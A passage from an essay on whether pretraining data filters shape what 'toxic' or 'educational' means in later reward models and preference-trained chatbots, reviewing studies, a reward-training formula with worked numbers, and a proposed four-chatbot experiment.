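The third premise is mostly a fact about current practice, with exceptions such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The effects also depend on whose language model developers start from. If a developer filters their own pretraining data but builds a reward model on Meta's Llama, the reward model inherits the effects of Meta's filters, not the developer's.

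Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, each based on Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", with those of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills".

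The Gemma-based models favoured relationship words more than the Llama-based models did, and achievement words less. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. The researchers found the same contrast in the probabilities the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after instruction training, so it began before anyone collected preferences for a reward model.

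They then tested the fourth premise by training their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the gap, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. A large gap remained in two reward models from another team after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

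These results support a modest version of the premise, in which preference training corrects inherited differences slowly and sometimes incompletely. The problem may be smaller for toxicity than these results suggest. People comparing two answers about tides rarely reveal whether they value love above freedom, so the data contain little that could correct a model's preference between the two. A dataset full of rude and polite answers might correct a mistaken idea of rudeness much faster.

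More importantly, Christian and colleagues compared families of models, not filters. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training methods as well as data, and the researchers didn't test which difference matters. They also measured reward models' scores but didn't train a chatbot on those scores to see how it would behave.

Longpre and colleagues isolated the effect of the pretraining text and found that it persisted through fine-tuning. They trained models on web pages from different years and then fine-tuned them for tasks on news, tweets and scientific papers. A one-year mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning examples lowered scores by 2.8 points, about seven times as much.

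### Two routes into the final model

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't cancel the effect of a pretraining filter. In the standard method, developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the result is a model that gives answer *y* with probability

*P*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *P*₀(*y*) is the probability before this training, *r*(*y*) is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula.

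The base model's tendencies affect the trained model through *P*₀, and also through *r* if developers build the reward model from the same base. Suppose a question about tides has only two possible answers, a full explanation and a one-line reply, and the reward model scores the explanation 3 points higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the explanation by e³, or about 20. A model that gave the explanation 10% of the time before this training would give it 69% of the time afterward. If a filter had made such explanations rare in pretraining, so that the model started at 0.1%, it would give the explanation 2% of the time afterward.

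A stronger reward can overcome this. A lead of 7 points instead of 3 would raise even the rare explanation to slightly more than half of all answers, but a lead that large requires a reward model that scores explanations highly.

### Text about toxicity and policies in plain words

The main argument against the four premises is that nobody needs to read abuse to learn what "toxic" means. News reports describe harassment, dictionaries define slurs, and websites publish rules for commenters. A model can learn the concept from such text, including text by people who disagree with the filter's definition.

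Some of the evidence fits this. Models trained on data that passed the strictest Perspective filter could still learn to recognise most toxic text from labelled examples. Li, Chen and colleagues also found traces of the concept in the model trained only on C4. Of the 50 tokens closest to its internal direction for toxicity, about 6 were toxic, compared with about 11 in the model trained with 4chan data. But no one has separated the effect of training on text about toxicity from the effect of training on toxic text that the filter missed. The answer probably also depends on the filter, since a classifier may keep a calm article about a slur when C4's word list would remove the article.

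Developers also don't have to reuse the filter's definition in later stages. They can write a new policy, as people do for guard models, that allows friendly insults but prohibits polite threats. The policy then replaces the only written version of the old definition.

This reply is strong on definitions, but a model still has to apply the policy to actual comments, and its ability to do that depends on its training data. Telling a model to allow reclaimed slurs won't help much if it can't distinguish them from hostile ones. Adding examples to the prompt might help. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had learned almost none of the biology, answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. But finding a fact in a passage is easier than judging a speaker's tone, so this result supports using examples only by analogy.

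A written policy is therefore likely to replace the filter's line between toxic and acceptable text, but less likely to make up for the text the filter removed. A pretraining filter doesn't fix what "toxic" will mean in later training, but it can make some meanings harder to teach, so the original conclusion is too strong.

### Which links researchers have measured

None of these six studies follows one definition from a filter, through a reward model, to the behaviour of the finished model. Any account of the whole process has to combine experiments on different models with different definitions.

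| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From filter to text | The filtering procedure itself | Certain for documents, leaky for subjects |
| From text to distinctions | Longpre and colleagues; Li, Chen and colleagues; Rathi and Radford | Measured in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters |
| From base model to reward model | Christian and colleagues | Measured between model families |
| From filter to reward model | None of the six | Inferred from the two links above |
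| From the reward model's inherited bias to final behaviour | The formula for reward training | Inferred |
| From pretraining text to behaviour after preference training | Li, Chen and colleagues | Measured for 4chan, without a separate reward model |

The inference is weakest for "educational". All the experiments in the table on filters and later training concern unwanted text, such as abuse or medical knowledge. An "educational" filter removes most of the web, so a model may have few ordinary pages to compare with the good ones. This might make it worse at judging what is educational. Longpre and colleagues found a similar effect for toxicity. But FineWeb-Edu still contains mediocre pages, and many pages discuss good and bad teaching.

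Researchers could test whether a filter's meaning survives later training by using Jigsaw's two definitions of a toxic comment. One requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, while the other accepts either. Researchers would filter one crawl with each definition and pretrain a base model on each version. They would then turn a copy of each base model into a reward model, using the same preference data, and train both base models with both reward models to produce four chatbots. The chatbots should differ by reward model if the filter's meaning carries over through the reward model, and by base model if it carries over through the base model's habits. Friendly insults and polite threats would be the most revealing test cases because only the looser definition covers them.
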